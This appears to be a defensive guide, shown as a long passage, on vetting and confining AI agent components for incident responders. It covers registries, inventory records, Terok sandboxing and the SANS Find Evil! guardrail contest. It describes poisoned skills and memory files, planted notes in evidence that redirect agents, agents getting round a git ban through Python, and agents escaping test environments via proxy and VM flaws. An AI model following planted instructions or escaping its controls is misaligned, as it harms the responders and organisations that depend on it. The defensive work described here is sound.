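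The files around a component also affect what the agent does. OWASP cites two flaws in Claude Code, both now fixed, that let settings in a downloaded repository run commands or steal an access key when the user opened the repository, before any warning appeared. A responder might well open an intruder's repository as evidence. OWASP also describes skills that write instructions into the agent's memory files, where they remain after the user removes the skill. The skill's hash would still match. It makes sense to also hash the agent's settings and memory files and compare the hashes before each case.

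A publisher can also sign a malicious version. The malicious versions of Amazon Q and postmark-mcp both reached users as official releases. npm warns that provenance does not guarantee a package is free of malicious code, so vetting is still needed to judge what a component does.

### How the registries compare

The table shows the main controls in four registries as of late 2026. The MCP column covers only the official registry, not the many marketplaces that build on it.

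| | npm | VS Code Marketplace | ClawHub | Official MCP registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | An account; optionally tied to a repository and workflow | A publisher account; optional badge for a verified domain | A GitHub account at least a week old | A GitHub account or domain that the publisher has proved to control |
| Signing | The registry signs packages; Sigstore attestations are optional | The marketplace signs extensions | No publisher signature required; some plugins have a hash | No signature on server code; a hash is compulsory only for MCPB bundles |
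| Immutable versions | Yes; nobody can reuse a version number | Each update needs a new version number | Each release creates a new version, and the history stays visible | Yes for the listing, but not for a remote server behind it |
| Malware scanning | Before release | Before release | Automatic, with several scanners | Left to package registries and marketplaces |
| Revocation | npm can hold or block a release; publishers can withdraw one under certain conditions | Microsoft can remove an extension, and VS Code then uninstalls it | ClawHub can hold, quarantine, revoke or hide a release and ban the publisher | Maintainers can remove malware; publishers can't delete their own listings |

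npm has tightened its controls most visibly this year. Since July, it has scanned each new package before anyone can install it, which usually takes about five minutes, as GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains. The change also introduced a metadata requirement for dual-use content, meaning software with both legitimate and harmful uses. That could affect a forensic tool that contains pieces of malware. Since September, maintainers have been unable to approve a staged release until the scan is complete, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The same update lets a project authorise several workflows to publish. A release needs to match only one of them, so a single loose configuration weakens the whole package.

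ClawHub gives a skill an audit status and a separate risk level. In OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the status runs from "Pass" to "Malicious", while the risk level describes how much damage the skill could do with the access it needs. This separation suits forensic tools, since a legitimate one may need very sensitive access. OpenClaw also warns that an audit is no guarantee. For plugins, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* says only that a listing "may" include hashes that the program can use to verify a download.

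On skills.sh, users can see audits by outside companies. One of these, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *npm-trusted-publishing* (2026), gives a "Pass", a date and a list of the downloads and commands in the skill. The date matters because a skill can become dangerous after it is audited. The copied Paperclip skills were harmless when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July and dangerous from 11 July, so a correct audit from 8 July could still have misled anyone who read it a week later.

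The official MCP registry stores only descriptions of servers and where to get them, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. It is still in preview, and its maintainers expect marketplaces to copy its entries and add their own checks. Model Context Protocol advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Servers packaged in MCPB, a single-file bundle format, must include a SHA-256 hash, but the registry does not validate it, so the harness or the team has to.

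Of these four, only the VS Code Marketplace has a way to remove a known malicious component from machines where it is already installed. Users of the other three have to hear about the problem and delete their copies themselves.

### Which guidance is binding

The texts below contain no law on how a security team must check a skill. Technical standards use words like "must", but those requirements apply only to people who want to conform to the standard or publish in a particular registry.

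| Text | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| MCP specification | Harnesses must distrust tool annotations unless the server is trusted | Binding on programs that claim to conform |
| Official MCP registry | Publishers must prove control of their namespace, and give a hash for MCPB bundles | Condition for a listing |
| Agent Skills standard | A skill must have a name and a description | Condition for a valid skill |
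| SLSA | Requirements for each build level | Binding on those who claim the level |
| OWASP's lists | Signatures, fixed hashes, public logs, private mirrors and inventories | Advice |
| NIST and CISA guidance | Verifiable releases, records of provenance and SBOMs | Advice, unless a contract or regulation requires it |

The Agent Skills standard has the largest gap in provenance and integrity checks. None of the six fields it defines for the top of a SKILL.md file is for a hash, a signature or a verified publisher. Authors can enter a name and a version number as free-form metadata, but nobody checks them.

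Two proposals would fill part of the gap. One, led by Cloudflare, is an index file in which a website lists its skills with a SHA-256 hash for each. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes adoption as early. The worked example in Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages* gives the hash of a single SKILL.md file. The index sits on the same website as the skills, so an intruder who takes over the site can replace both. The hash is more useful if a team copies it into its own records when it reviews the skill.

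The other proposal is a March 2026 Internet-Draft published through the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards. It would have agents reject any skill whose address falls outside a declared "trust root", such as one organisation's GitHub page. A skill published by someone who registered that organisation's abandoned account name would pass this check. The draft has no effect unless the IETF or the makers of agents adopt it.

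According to the scanner maker SkillShield, OWASP's late-2025 list for agentic applications covers compromised tool servers, poisoned plugins and malicious registries under a single heading. In its more specific list for skills, OWASP recommends that registries publicly log every publication, update and deletion, that teams pin every component to a hash, and that a person approve each update.

Teams can use most of this advice now, but the Agent Skills standard does not yet provide for rejecting all unsigned skills. OWASP's sample Claude Code configuration includes a "signature_required" field, which Agent Skills does not define. A team that copies it should test whether an unsigned skill fails to install. OWASP's sample code for checking a signature reads only one file. If that file is SKILL.md, an attacker could change the scripts next to it without invalidating the signature.

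For a later standard, OWASP proposes a manifest with the author's signing key, a hash of the whole package and a list of permitted files and internet addresses. The manifest is part of the package, so writing the hash into it would change the package and make the hash wrong. The standard would therefore have to specify what the hash leaves out.

US government guidance mostly covers software in general. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework recommends that producers keep provenance data on the parts of each release and give customers a way to verify the release. The Commerce Department's 2021 list of minimum contents for an SBOM includes each part's supplier, name and version, and CISA, the national cybersecurity agency, proposed adding a hash in 2025. This guidance works well for a tool server, which is an ordinary program, but poorly for a skill's instructions, because a list of libraries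 does not include a sentence that tells the agent to install another one.

In January 2026, NIST's centre for AI standards requested public comments on the security of AI agents. OWASP presents the request as an official acknowledgement that the problem is unsolved. The request imposes no duties on anyone, so for now a security team that wants binding rules has to write them into its own policy and supplier contracts.

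### An inventory record for the memory-forensics skill

OWASP advises organisations to record each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer, latest scan result and time of last check. For incident response, the record also needs the vetting results and the values that the admission rule compares. The following example is invented, with shortened hashes, and assumes that the team vetted the skill and then packed and signed its own copy.

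| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and type | memory-forensics, skill |
| Version | Author's version 1.2, commit 4be1…70c9 |
| Original source | Public registry listing and the GitHub repository it links to |
| Author | One GitHub account; real identity unknown |
| Author's signature and attestation | None |
| Approved hash | SHA-256 a93f…18d2, for the team's archive |
| Allowed signer | The security team's release workflow |
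| Expected source and build | Internal repository, commit 82d0…f6a1; packed by the release workflow |
| Contents | SKILL.md, two Python scripts and one saved manual page |
| Depends on | Volatility 3, a memory-analysis program with its own record |
| Outside addresses | None; the team replaced one link with the saved manual page |
| Permitted access | Read one copied memory image and write to the case folder; no administrator rights or internet |
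| Latest scan | 5 October 2026: "suspicious", three findings, all explained in the review notes |
| Known limits | Tested only on Windows memory images |
| Reviewed and approved | 6 October 2026, by two named analysts |
| Installed | 6 October 2026, on response workstation 2, by the first analyst |
| Hash last checked | 7 October 2026, 08:00 UTC |
| Next review | Before any new version, or by 6 January 2027 |

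The empty field for the author's signature should stay in the record, because a colleague who saw only the team's signature might later assume that someone had verified the author. The list of dependencies is a small SBOM, and it lets the team find this skill if Volatility ever has a malicious release. The commit identifier lets a reviewer compare the next version with this one and read only the changes.

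Nobody recorded the version or hash of the log-search server in the build-server case. Under the admission rule, the installer would therefore refuse it, and the responder would have to search the logs through the SIEM's own console that night.

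## Limiting what the agent and its tools can do

Even a careful team may approve a malicious component, or connect a legitimate one that returns text written by an intruder. The damage then depends on what the agent and its tools can access. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs, limits that damage. For example, the memory-forensics skill in the build-server case needs to read only one file.

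| Limit | Attack it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence mounted read-only | A component alters or deletes evidence | The component copies the evidence elsewhere |
| Typed functions in place of a shell | Planted text gets the agent to run any command the intruder likes | The agent misuses a permitted function or misreads its output |
| Separate, short-lived credentials for each tool server | The log-search server borrows the endpoint server's login to isolate machines | A server misuses its own login until it expires |
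| Restricted outbound network | A skill sends a memory dump to an unknown address | Data leaves through a permitted address |
| Disposable machine | Malware stays on the workstation for the next case | Malware does its work during the present case |
| Human approval of changes | A planted note leads the agent to isolate the backup server | The responder approves a believable but wrong request |
| Logs the agent cannot edit | A component hides what it did | The harm happens, and the team learns of it afterwards |

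### Read-only evidence and typed functions

A read-only mount lets programs read the files on a disk or in a folder but not change them. Something outside the agent's control has to enforce this, because a program with root access can often remount the disk with writing allowed. A file server that refuses all writes from the response workstation is safer than a setting on the workstation itself.

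*The Speed Problem*, an unofficial copy of the contest page for SANS's Find Evil! hackathon, recommends giving the agent typed functions instead of a function that runs any shell command. A typed function does one job and accepts only arguments of a fixed kind. For example, get_amcache() reads a Windows record of programs. An agent limited to such functions can't delete a disk image, because none of them does that.

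Keeping the shell and forbidding certain commands is an easier alternative, but it works badly. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that got around a ban on the git command by using Git through a Python script. The same method would work for almost any other command.

Typed functions have to replace the shell to limit what an agent can do. The tool server in vinayvobbili's contest entry, find-evil, has no function for damaging evidence, and he writes that this makes it impossible for the agent to do so. But he attached the server to Protocol SIFT, where Claude Code also has a shell, so the agent can still damage evidence that way unless the permission settings prevent it. According to *mulder*, the package page for the winning entry, Mulder's harness switches off every tool built into Claude Code,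 including the shell, file access and web search, so that only Mulder's own functions remain.

A typed function can also be badly written. If a function for reading evidence files accepts any file name, an agent could read the responder's SSH keys through path traversal, by giving a name that contains "../" (meaning "one folder up"). Typed functions can also have the command-injection flaw found in tool servers, where a file name is run as a command.

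### Terok, a container with four guards

Vyskočil and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to the agent itself. They want a coding agent to work for long periods without supervision, with a full shell, and they put the limits around it. Their open-source program Terok treats the model, any text that the model reads and any code that it writes as untrusted. It has four safeguards:

- Each task runs in its own container, a closed-off environment with its own files, which does not have root rights on the host computer. A small virtual machine, which gives stronger separation, is available as an experimental option.
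- A firewall outside the container blocks every outgoing connection except those on a list for that task. When the agent attempts a new one, the user gets a notification and can allow or refuse it.
- A credential vault keeps access keys outside the container. The agent sends its requests without the real key, and a proxy (a program that passes traffic on) inserts it on the way out.
- A Git gateway gives the agent a local copy of the code repository. The agent can change this copy freely, and the user decides which changes go on to the real one.

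An agent in a container can still leak anything stored there, including the key it needs to reach its own model. Vyskočil and colleagues initially expected the container to be enough, but they also needed a vault, which lets the agent use a secret without ever holding it.

Suppose the responder had run a hostile memory-forensics skill in Terok. Its script would search for SSH keys and cloud logins but find none, because her home folder is not in the container. If it then tried to upload the memory dump, the firewall would block the connection to the unknown address and log the attempt. She could delete the container afterwards. The skill could still have left the intruder's process out of its findings, because none of the four safeguards checks whether the findings are true.

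The vault prevents a hostile script from stealing the key, but the script can still misuse it by sending its own requests through the same proxy while the session lasts. The key should therefore have narrow permissions and expire quickly, even if the agent never sees it.

A more basic limit in incident response is that Terok's container protects only the computer it runs on. A request to isolate a server can do harm elsewhere, over a connection the responder has deliberately allowed. Terok's Git gateway holds code changes until someone has reviewed them, but Terok has no similar check for changes to live machines.

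The paper explains what each safeguard is for but reports no attacks on Terok, so it does not show how well the safeguards hold. It also assumes that nobody breaks out of the container and that the model's provider is honest. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* gives two reasons to worry about such assumptions. Researchers found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine with write access to the host Mac's entire file system. In an attack called SharedRoot, a Linux kernel flaw gave the attacker root inside the virtual machine, and therefore access to the Mac's files. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy meant to control outgoing traffic.

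A container for evidence work should hold one case and have no shared folders except the read-only evidence and an empty folder for results. The list of permitted network addresses also needs care, because if it includes a public code-hosting site, a script could upload the evidence there under a stranger's account. For most analysis of copied evidence, the agent only needs to reach its model, so a team that runs the model itself doesn't need internet access.

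### Find Evil! and how SANS judged it

The largest public test of such limits in forensic work is Find Evil!, which SANS ran from 15 April to 15 June 2026, with more than $22,000 in prizes. Entrants had to extend Protocol SIFT, the set-up Lee demonstrated earlier in the year, into an agent that could investigate on its own and prove its findings.

SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* gives the totals. There were 4,413 participants and 291 submissions, of which 123 met the entry requirements and went to the judges. Ninety practising incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations, or about 14 for each finalist. The judging had three rounds:

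1. Judges ran the agents on real case data and scored them.
2. Judges attacked the safeguards. They tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation, using tampering, path traversal and command injection.
3. Before SANS named the winners, judges reran the finalists on evidence that the teams had never seen and traced the findings back to the original files.

The third round deserves the most credit because it used unseen evidence, which removes much of the advantage an agent can gain when its builder tunes it to a practice case. The scores are harder to interpret, since two entries with the same score may have faced quite different attacks. The contest page listed six criteria, including whether someone had tried to bypass the guardrails. But when it announced its results broadcast, SANS Institute (2026) said that no rubric existed for grading an autonomous investigation, so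 the judges built their own methods and several wrote their own test programs.

SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) describes the designs, and the table adds figures from the results page.

| Place and entry | How the harness limits the model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mulder | About 140 typed functions and no shell; every finding must cite a logged tool call | On one judge's own test image, it found 119 of 143 traces of compromise |
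| 2. TRUDI | More than 15 checks in the tool server | Given a briefing with planted false indicators, it ran its tools, found nothing and rejected the briefing |
| 3. Camel | The model writes code, but only with a fixed set of forensic functions and inside a sandbox | Judges could trace a finding to the exact script and command |
| 4. FindEvil | 45 typed functions; an automatic check of the program's source code blocks writing | 98.6 per cent recall on 552 attacks; 102 security tests |
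| 5. Protocol SIFT++ | A second agent, the Skeptic, reruns tools to try to disprove each finding | Refused 14 of 14 destructive attempts, and the evidence hash stayed the same |

(FindEvil is a different program from vinayvobbili's find-evil, which did not win.)

The 14 refusals are a good sign, but the sample is small. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, 14 refusals would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a check written in code, which always gives the same answer to the same request. For such a check, the variety of the attempts matters more, and SANS does not list them.

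FindEvil's 98.6 per cent seems to measure how many simulated attacks the agent found in evidence, not how many attacks on itself it resisted. It corresponds to about eight misses, and SANS gives no false-positive rate. During development, the team found two security flaws in its own guardrails and published the fixes, which is more useful for judging the guardrails than the detection rate. Since this software was written specifically to be safe, the flaws suggest that the other entries had some too.

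Protocol SIFT++ also had a perfect score on a case called M57, with nothing missed and nothing invented. M57 has a public answer key, so this is weaker evidence than the reruns on unseen data. In another test the Skeptic withdrew a rootkit finding that the system had earlier confirmed. (A rootkit is malware that hides itself from the operating system.)

### How Mulder enforces its limits

According to Mulder's documentation, each finding must include the identifier of a tool call. The tool server looks up the identifier in its log and rejects the finding if no such call took place. Ordinary code performs this check, so a persuasive explanation from the model can't change the result. The check is well suited to catching citations of nonexistent evidence, such as RAPTOR's in the Cline case.

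The check covers only the citation, so a model could cite a genuine list of processes and still name the wrong one as hostile. Mulder's scores show how much room for error this leaves. They come from tests by its builder, Caleb Evans, who ran it three times with each of three models on a public NIST practice case with 20 known facts and published every report.

| Model | Stated the exact fact | Found at least related evidence | Contradicted by the answer key |
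|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

These are medians, and the runs varied by up to 15 percentage points. The harness was identical each time, so the guardrails did not make up for a weaker model. A team should therefore test the harness with the model it will use.

Mulder restricts the model more than it restricts its own software. Its suggested container command attaches the evidence read-only, but also uses Docker's "privileged" option, which removes most of the separation between the container and the host. Some forensic programs probably need this option to open disk images. The command also puts the model's access key inside the container, which Terok's vault avoids. None of this gives the model a way to do harm, since it has no shell. But if one of the 35 or more forensic programs in the container were malicious,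 or had a flaw that a malicious file could exploit, it could read the key. With root in the container, it could probably also reach the host's disks, including the evidence.

The way Mulder receives its instructions has a second weak point. A responder can put a file called MULDER.md in the evidence folder, and Mulder adds it to the prompt in every phase of the investigation. A file of that name inside a disk image should have no effect. But if the evidence is a folder of files copied directly from the victim's machine, an intruder who has read the documentation might have left a MULDER.md among them, so the responder should check for one before starting.

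### Was this a "solved-problem milestone"?

The SANS Institute reports that almost all of the 123 entries blocked attempts to alter the systems under investigation. It concludes that fabrication is "effectively ruled out", and on its results page it calls the guardrails "a solved-problem milestone for the field".

Limiting an agent's tools can solve one narrow problem, which is stopping the model from damaging a copied disk. A builder can do this by removing the shell, mounting the evidence read-only and offering only functions that read, and many of the entrants managed it within two months. The evidence is incomplete, though, because SANS Institute does not publish how many attacks each entry faced or how many got through. Its results page ends with five questions for buyers of such agents, including one about tampering, path traversal and command injection, and SANS says all five "broke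 real submissions".

The entries largely ruled out findings that weren't based on any tool output, but the wider claim goes too far. Mulder, the winning entry, still contradicted the answer key on a tenth of the items in its builder's own tests with the best model.

SANS's accounts also mention no test with a malicious component. The judges' reported attacks targeted an agent whose tools were not malicious. A malicious forensic program inside the harness could return a false list of processes, and Mulder would log the output, hash it and accept a finding that cites it, leaving no irregularity in the audit trail.

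They also don't mention instructions hidden in the evidence, like those that misled agents in the experiments on logs and disk images. The closest case is TRUDI's false briefing, which shows that the agent would check a claim and drop it. But that claim came from the person giving the task, and it was a list of indicators that a tool could look up. The briefing didn't test how the agent would handle a planted note that looks like a colleague's repair advice. Judges may have tried such a note without SANS reporting it, but a team shouldn't assume they did.

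The contest was mostly about analysing evidence. Connecting an agent to a live machine or log store was one of seven suggested projects, and none of the reported results involves isolating a machine or disabling an account. vinayvobbili's entry could propose blocks but had no function to carry them out. That is a sound choice for a forensic tool, but it doesn't show how an agent could safely contain an attack.

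### The winners become components

In its April launch announcement, SANS Institute (2026) set a goal of two or three packages that any practitioner could install. The winners now ship with the SIFT Workstation, which has roughly 60,000 downloads a year, but SANS gives conflicting accounts of how many are included. According to the 27 August press release, all five are already installed, while according to the results page, only Mulder and TRUDI will be included, in the next version. The *SIFT Workstation* download page has offered an image last updated on 24 April, which can't contain any of them. Responders should check which of the tools are in their own copy.

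An agent that comes with a trusted workstation is a component like any other, but people may vet it less because SANS chose it. One person built Mulder, and according to the SANS Institute he had no security background when he started. An attacker who took over his account, as attackers took over Trivy's release process, could get malicious code onto machines that hold evidence from many companies. The 60,000 downloads are only an upper limit on the yearly reach, since many users will never add the model key that the agents need.

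Mulder's releases on PyPI, the Python package registry, carry attestations that a team can check. Its set-up command downloads a further 2.2 GB of detection rules and helper programs in fixed versions, and these need approval too. Protocol SIFT and vinayvobbili's entry are harder to check because the installation command for each runs whatever script is in a GitHub repository at that moment.

### Fast containment without a master key

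Some responders will object that these limits are impractical during a real incident. They will argue that an intruder won't wait while someone grants permissions, so the agent needs broad write access from the start. Vendors already use this argument to sell products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own when it has high confidence. The announcement shows that there is demand for such agents, but not that this one makes few mistakes.

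The objection is right about speed. It doesn't follow that the agent has to hold the access all the time. A company can put a small program, a broker, between the agent and the EDR console, on a separate machine. It would work like this:

1. The agent requests one action on one machine, such as isolating the laptop of a named employee, and gives a reason.
2. The broker compares the request with rules that the team wrote beforehand. For example, it may isolate up to five ordinary laptops an hour without approval, but a backup server always needs a person.
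3. If the rules require it, the broker sends the request to the responder on call.
4. The broker issues a credential that works for that action on that machine and expires after two minutes.
5. The broker records the request, the rule and the result.

Many consoles may not be able to issue such a narrow credential. In that case, the broker can keep the broad credential and carry out the action itself, so the agent never has the credential.

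The agent could then carry out routine containment without waiting for a person. In the earlier example, a false user name in the login records led the agent to isolate the backup server. That request would have stopped at step 2. An intruder could still get five laptops disconnected, but that would be only a nuisance.

The same separation should apply to reading. The log-search server needs a credential that can only search the SIEM and is valid for one shift. It should also run under its own account or in its own container, because two local tool servers that run as the same user can usually read each other's settings, including any credentials stored there.

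Someone has to build the broker and write its rules before an incident. The broker also becomes a target because it can do everything the agent can't. It depends on the company's login system, which the intruder may already control, so the team needs a way to act by hand without the broker. Find Evil! reported no tests of such an arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than measurements.

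### Do people read approval requests?

Vyskočil and colleagues accept that asking the user to confirm each command is effective when the user checks every one, but they expect most developers to choose "allow all" eventually. This prediction seems plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

The closest measurement cited comes from Siddiq and colleagues, who studied more than 33,000 changes that agents had proposed to software projects. They found that reviewing the changes properly takes a growing amount of work, especially for thorough security checks. This supports the idea that agents can produce more than people can comfortably review, but the study doesn't measure how often a tired responder approves a harmful request. Teams have no good figure to borrow for that, but they can measure their own rate by slipping a few wrong requests into an exercise and counting how many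 their analysts approve.

Agents can make too many tool calls for a person to approve each one. Mulder made 773 in the investigation that SANS praised and, according to Mulder's own page, 1,508 in a run on 11 systems and 120 GB of evidence. At ten seconds each, approving them would take about two hours in the first case and more than four in the second. Hardly any of those calls could change anything, so a team loses little by letting read-only functions run without approval and requiring it only for the few that write.

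For those few, the approval request has to include information that the agent did not write. A responder who sees only "Isolate BK-02 because it is the source of the suspicious connections" is likely to approve it. If the broker adds from the company's own inventory that BK-02 holds the only current backups, the responder has a reason to stop. The broker could also show where the agent's explanation came from, in this case a user name that someone had typed into a public login page.

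Terok's firewall has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its notifications ask the user to allow or refuse each new address. During an incident, it is safer to block connections to unknown addresses and have a second person change the list of allowed addresses.

### Logs that the agent cannot edit

Any of these limits could fail, so the team also needs a record it can trust. SANS advises investigators to treat an agent's tool-call records, tool-server settings and installed plugins as evidence, since they show what the agent was permitted to do and which tools it called.

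Mulder records each call and a hash of its output in a log that the harness only appends to, but someone with root on the machine could change both the output and the log. One Find Evil! entry used a keyed hash and kept the key out of the agent's reach, and a judge, Kenneth G. Hartman, singled this out. Without the key, a component can't produce a valid hash for a forged entry.

A simpler method is to send each record to another computer as soon as it is created, using a login that can add records but not read or delete them. Elastic (2026) describes its security team collecting activity records from Claude Code and Claude Cowork in roughly this way, through the agents' built-in export function. A hostile component on the workstation might switch off the export or feed it false records, but it couldn't delete the records already sent. The responder's log-search server should not be able to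 write to that store.

Investigators also need to check the agent's records against other sources, because a model can report a command it never ran. *AgentDFIR*, an open-source tool for investigating coding agents, sorts each action by the evidence for it. An action is "reported" if only the model mentioned it, "observed" if the session log contains the tool call, "corroborated" if separate records from the machine or the network confirm it, and "contradicted" if those records show it never happened.

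Comparing the firewall and session logs is just as useful for finding activity that the agent did not start. If the firewall recorded an attempt to reach an unknown address at 2.20 a.m. and no tool call in the session log explains it, something on the responder's machine made the attempt without the agent. In the build-server case, the first things to check would be the two scripts that came with the memory-forensics skill.

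## Preparing the toolset and recovering when it is compromised

Suppose the responder in the build-server case finds that one of the skill's two scripts made the unexplained connection. She has to stop the agent, work out what the script could reach and decide which of the night's conclusions still hold. If the team has a short list of approved components and a clean copy of each, she can rebuild her tools and carry on. Otherwise she has to investigate a second intrusion with tools she can't trust.

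### A small kit with owners and known answers

A team should pick one component for each job it expects to do and leave out the rest. Components can be dangerous in combination, so the review work grows faster than the number of components. Going from five components to ten raises the number of pairs to review from 10 to 45.

The team needs an offline copy of everything in the kit, including installers, libraries, saved manual pages and the inventory, because an intruder may control the company's Git server or the responders may have cut the internet connection themselves. The team should keep the copies on storage that ordinary company logins can't change, and should still compare their hashes with a separate list before using them. Nelson and colleagues recommend a similar check for anything an organisation restores from.

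Each component also needs an owner and a deputy. The owner follows new releases, decides when to update, reruns the tests and can withdraw the component. A post-mortem on the Hugging Face intrusion, which SANS summarises, recommends a named human owner for agents too, and advance authority to shut them down. The person on call should be able to stop an agent without first having to find a director.

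The owner tests the kit on cases with known answers, for example:

- A memory image with a hidden process, and a clean one without. A skill that always reported a hidden process would pass the first test and fail the second.
- A set of logs in which a stolen account reaches four machines.
- The same logs with a planted note that blames the backup server.
- Two practice machines, one that the agent may isolate and one that the broker must refuse to isolate without approval.

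The owner should run each test case more than once because an agent's output varies. They should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the harness or a component, and keep the expected answers where the agent can't read them.

Most of these steps correspond to outcomes in the NIST guide, which rates each one's priority for incident response.

| Outcome in the guide by Nelson and colleagues | Priority | What it means for a responder's agent |
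|---|---|---|
| Keep inventories of software and services | Medium | List every skill, plugin and tool server as well as the agent |
| Establish roles and authority | Medium | Name the owners, and the people who may approve or stop a tool |
| Assess authenticity and integrity before use | Medium | Apply the admission rule to each package |
| Prevent unauthorised software | Medium | Let response workstations install only from the kit |
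| Assess, record and track exceptions | Medium | Write down an emergency route |
| Learn from tests and exercises | High | Run the known-answer cases and rehearse a failure of the main model |

The guide has no specific advice on coding agents. It states the intended outcome for integrity checks, unauthorised software and exceptions, but not how to achieve it. A team could therefore list "Claude Code" in its software inventory, leave out a text-only skill, and believe it had followed NIST's recommendations.

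### A self-hosted model, tested in advance

Hugging Face's responders had to change models mid-investigation because hosted models refused the work. Some security teams can get special access to less restrictive models. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) describes a toolkit for finding the files that coding agents leave on a computer, built with models from OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Such access helps, but it still depends on the provider and an internet connection. SANS says a fallback should be a tested model, not an exception process.

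DeGrazia adds in *When Frontier Models Say No* that a local model can cost less for large volumes of data and isn't subject to a provider's rate limits. She teaches a course on local models but doesn't recommend using only those. Cyber Triage's *When Not to Use GenAI* warns that small, general-purpose local models have the highest risk of errors. In the tests of Mulder, GLM-5 contradicted the answer key twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, so a team should expect to check a fallback model's work more closely.

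The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* recommends confirming that the fallback model can analyse malicious code during a live response, and rehearsing what to do if the main model refuses. The test should use the real harness, real attack commands and a log as long as one from a serious incident, because a model that copes with fifty lines may be far too slow with 17,000 events.

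Schmalbach points out that, besides storing the model's files, responders need enough computing power, an isolated workspace, logged tool use and human review. The program that runs the model is also a component of the toolset. The computer it runs on will hold case data, so the team has to protect that computer as carefully as the evidence. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) found prompt histories among the traces left by three such programs, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp.

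### An emergency route for a tool outside the kit

No kit covers everything. Suppose the build server runs an unusual operating system, and the only working instructions for analysing its memory are in the skill the responder found in the registry. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to have procedures ready for important processes that they may need urgently. For an unvetted analysis tool, the procedure could be:

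1. **Request.** The responder writes down what the tool will do and why nothing in the kit can do it.
2. **Approval.** The incident lead approves the request. If she is the lead herself, a second person named in the plan decides. The approver confirms that the limits below are in place and doesn't have to judge the code.
3. **Transfer.** She downloads the skill on a separate machine without case data, records its hash and runs a quick scan. She then copies it to a disposable machine started from a stored image.
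4. **Evidence.** The disposable machine gets a copy of the memory dump. The original stays elsewhere, with its hash on record.
5. **Credentials.** The machine holds no logins for the SIEM, the EDR console, cloud accounts or anything else in use.
6. **Network.** The machine can reach only the team's own model server, which has no internet connection either.
7. **Results.** A person reads the output and confirms anything important with another tool before acting on it.
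8. **Expiry.** Permission ends after eight hours. The team saves the machine's disk and the agent's transcript, then deletes the machine.
9. **Full review.** Within a week, someone other than the responder vets the skill. It then joins the kit or goes on a list of refused components.

The network limit is the hardest to meet. An agent that uses a hosted model can't work without an outside connection, so a team without a fallback model would have to run the scripts by hand.

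The responder shouldn't paste the results straight into the agent that has the endpoint server attached, because a hostile skill could write instructions into its report.

The expiry time stops a one-night exception from becoming permanent. Nelson and colleagues' examples of containment measures include an emergency workaround that a team must remove within hours and a temporary one that it removes within two weeks. Eight hours is a reasonable limit for a skill that nobody has read.

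This route works only for analysis. A tool that isolates machines needs a live credential, so it can't meet the conditions. The responder should isolate machines herself through the EDR console.

### What waiting costs

Responders have good reason to work quickly. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, according to SANS, so a log analysis that took days could have finished after the intruder had done most of the damage. An intruder on a build server may be minutes away from altering the company's product.

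A simple calculation seems to strengthen the case for installing a tool immediately. Let *p* be the chance that the tool is hostile, *L* the loss if it is, and *D* the loss from delaying installation. If nothing else differs, installing immediately leads to a smaller loss on average when *D* is greater than *p* × *L*. At the lowest surveyed rate of malicious skills, 0.16 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 625 times *D*. At the highest rate, 11.9 per cent, *L* needs to be only about eight times *D*.

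Based on the first figure, installing an unknown skill in an emergency may be a reasonable risk, but the surveyed rates don't apply to a skill that an intruder has prepared for the responder's company. The possible loss is also unusually large here, because a stolen signing key could let the intruder attack every customer.

With the emergency route, responders do not have to choose between installing the skill with full access and waiting half a day for vetting. If the image and the approver are ready, the only delay is starting a machine and copying the files. The skill could still give a false result, but it would have no direct way to send the evidence out or access a live system.

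The responder can use the EDR console to isolate the build server before analyzing the evidence, and leave the server running so that its memory is still available. This stops the company's software releases for the night but gives her time for the analysis. If the intruder has already reached other machines, she has less time, and a tested kit is more useful to her than any exception.

### Stopping the agent and saving its records

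None of the published post-mortems covered so far describes a response team whose own agent ran a malicious component. Hugging Face reported no such problem, and the Cline and Trivy accounts describe attacks on those projects' releases. The order of steps below is therefore based on how agents store data and on mistakes made in those other incidents. No response team has shown that it works in such a case.

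1. Isolate the workstation from the network and pause the agent, but leave the computer on.
2. At the same time, have a colleague on a clean machine cancel the credentials that can change live systems.
3. Copy the workstation's memory and then its disk.
4. Use the saved settings to list every other credential the component could reach, and cancel those too.
5. Block the component in the team's installer and private mirror, then search for every copy.
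6. Rebuild the affected machines.
7. Issue new credentials to the rebuilt machines.
8. Recheck the findings and the decisions that followed from them.

Isolating the workstation doesn't stop an intruder who has already copied the EDR login from using it elsewhere, so the team has to revoke the login at the same time. The team copies the disk before removing anything because the malicious files and the agent's settings show what the component could do. It issues new credentials only after rebuilding the workstation, since any remaining malware could steal those too.

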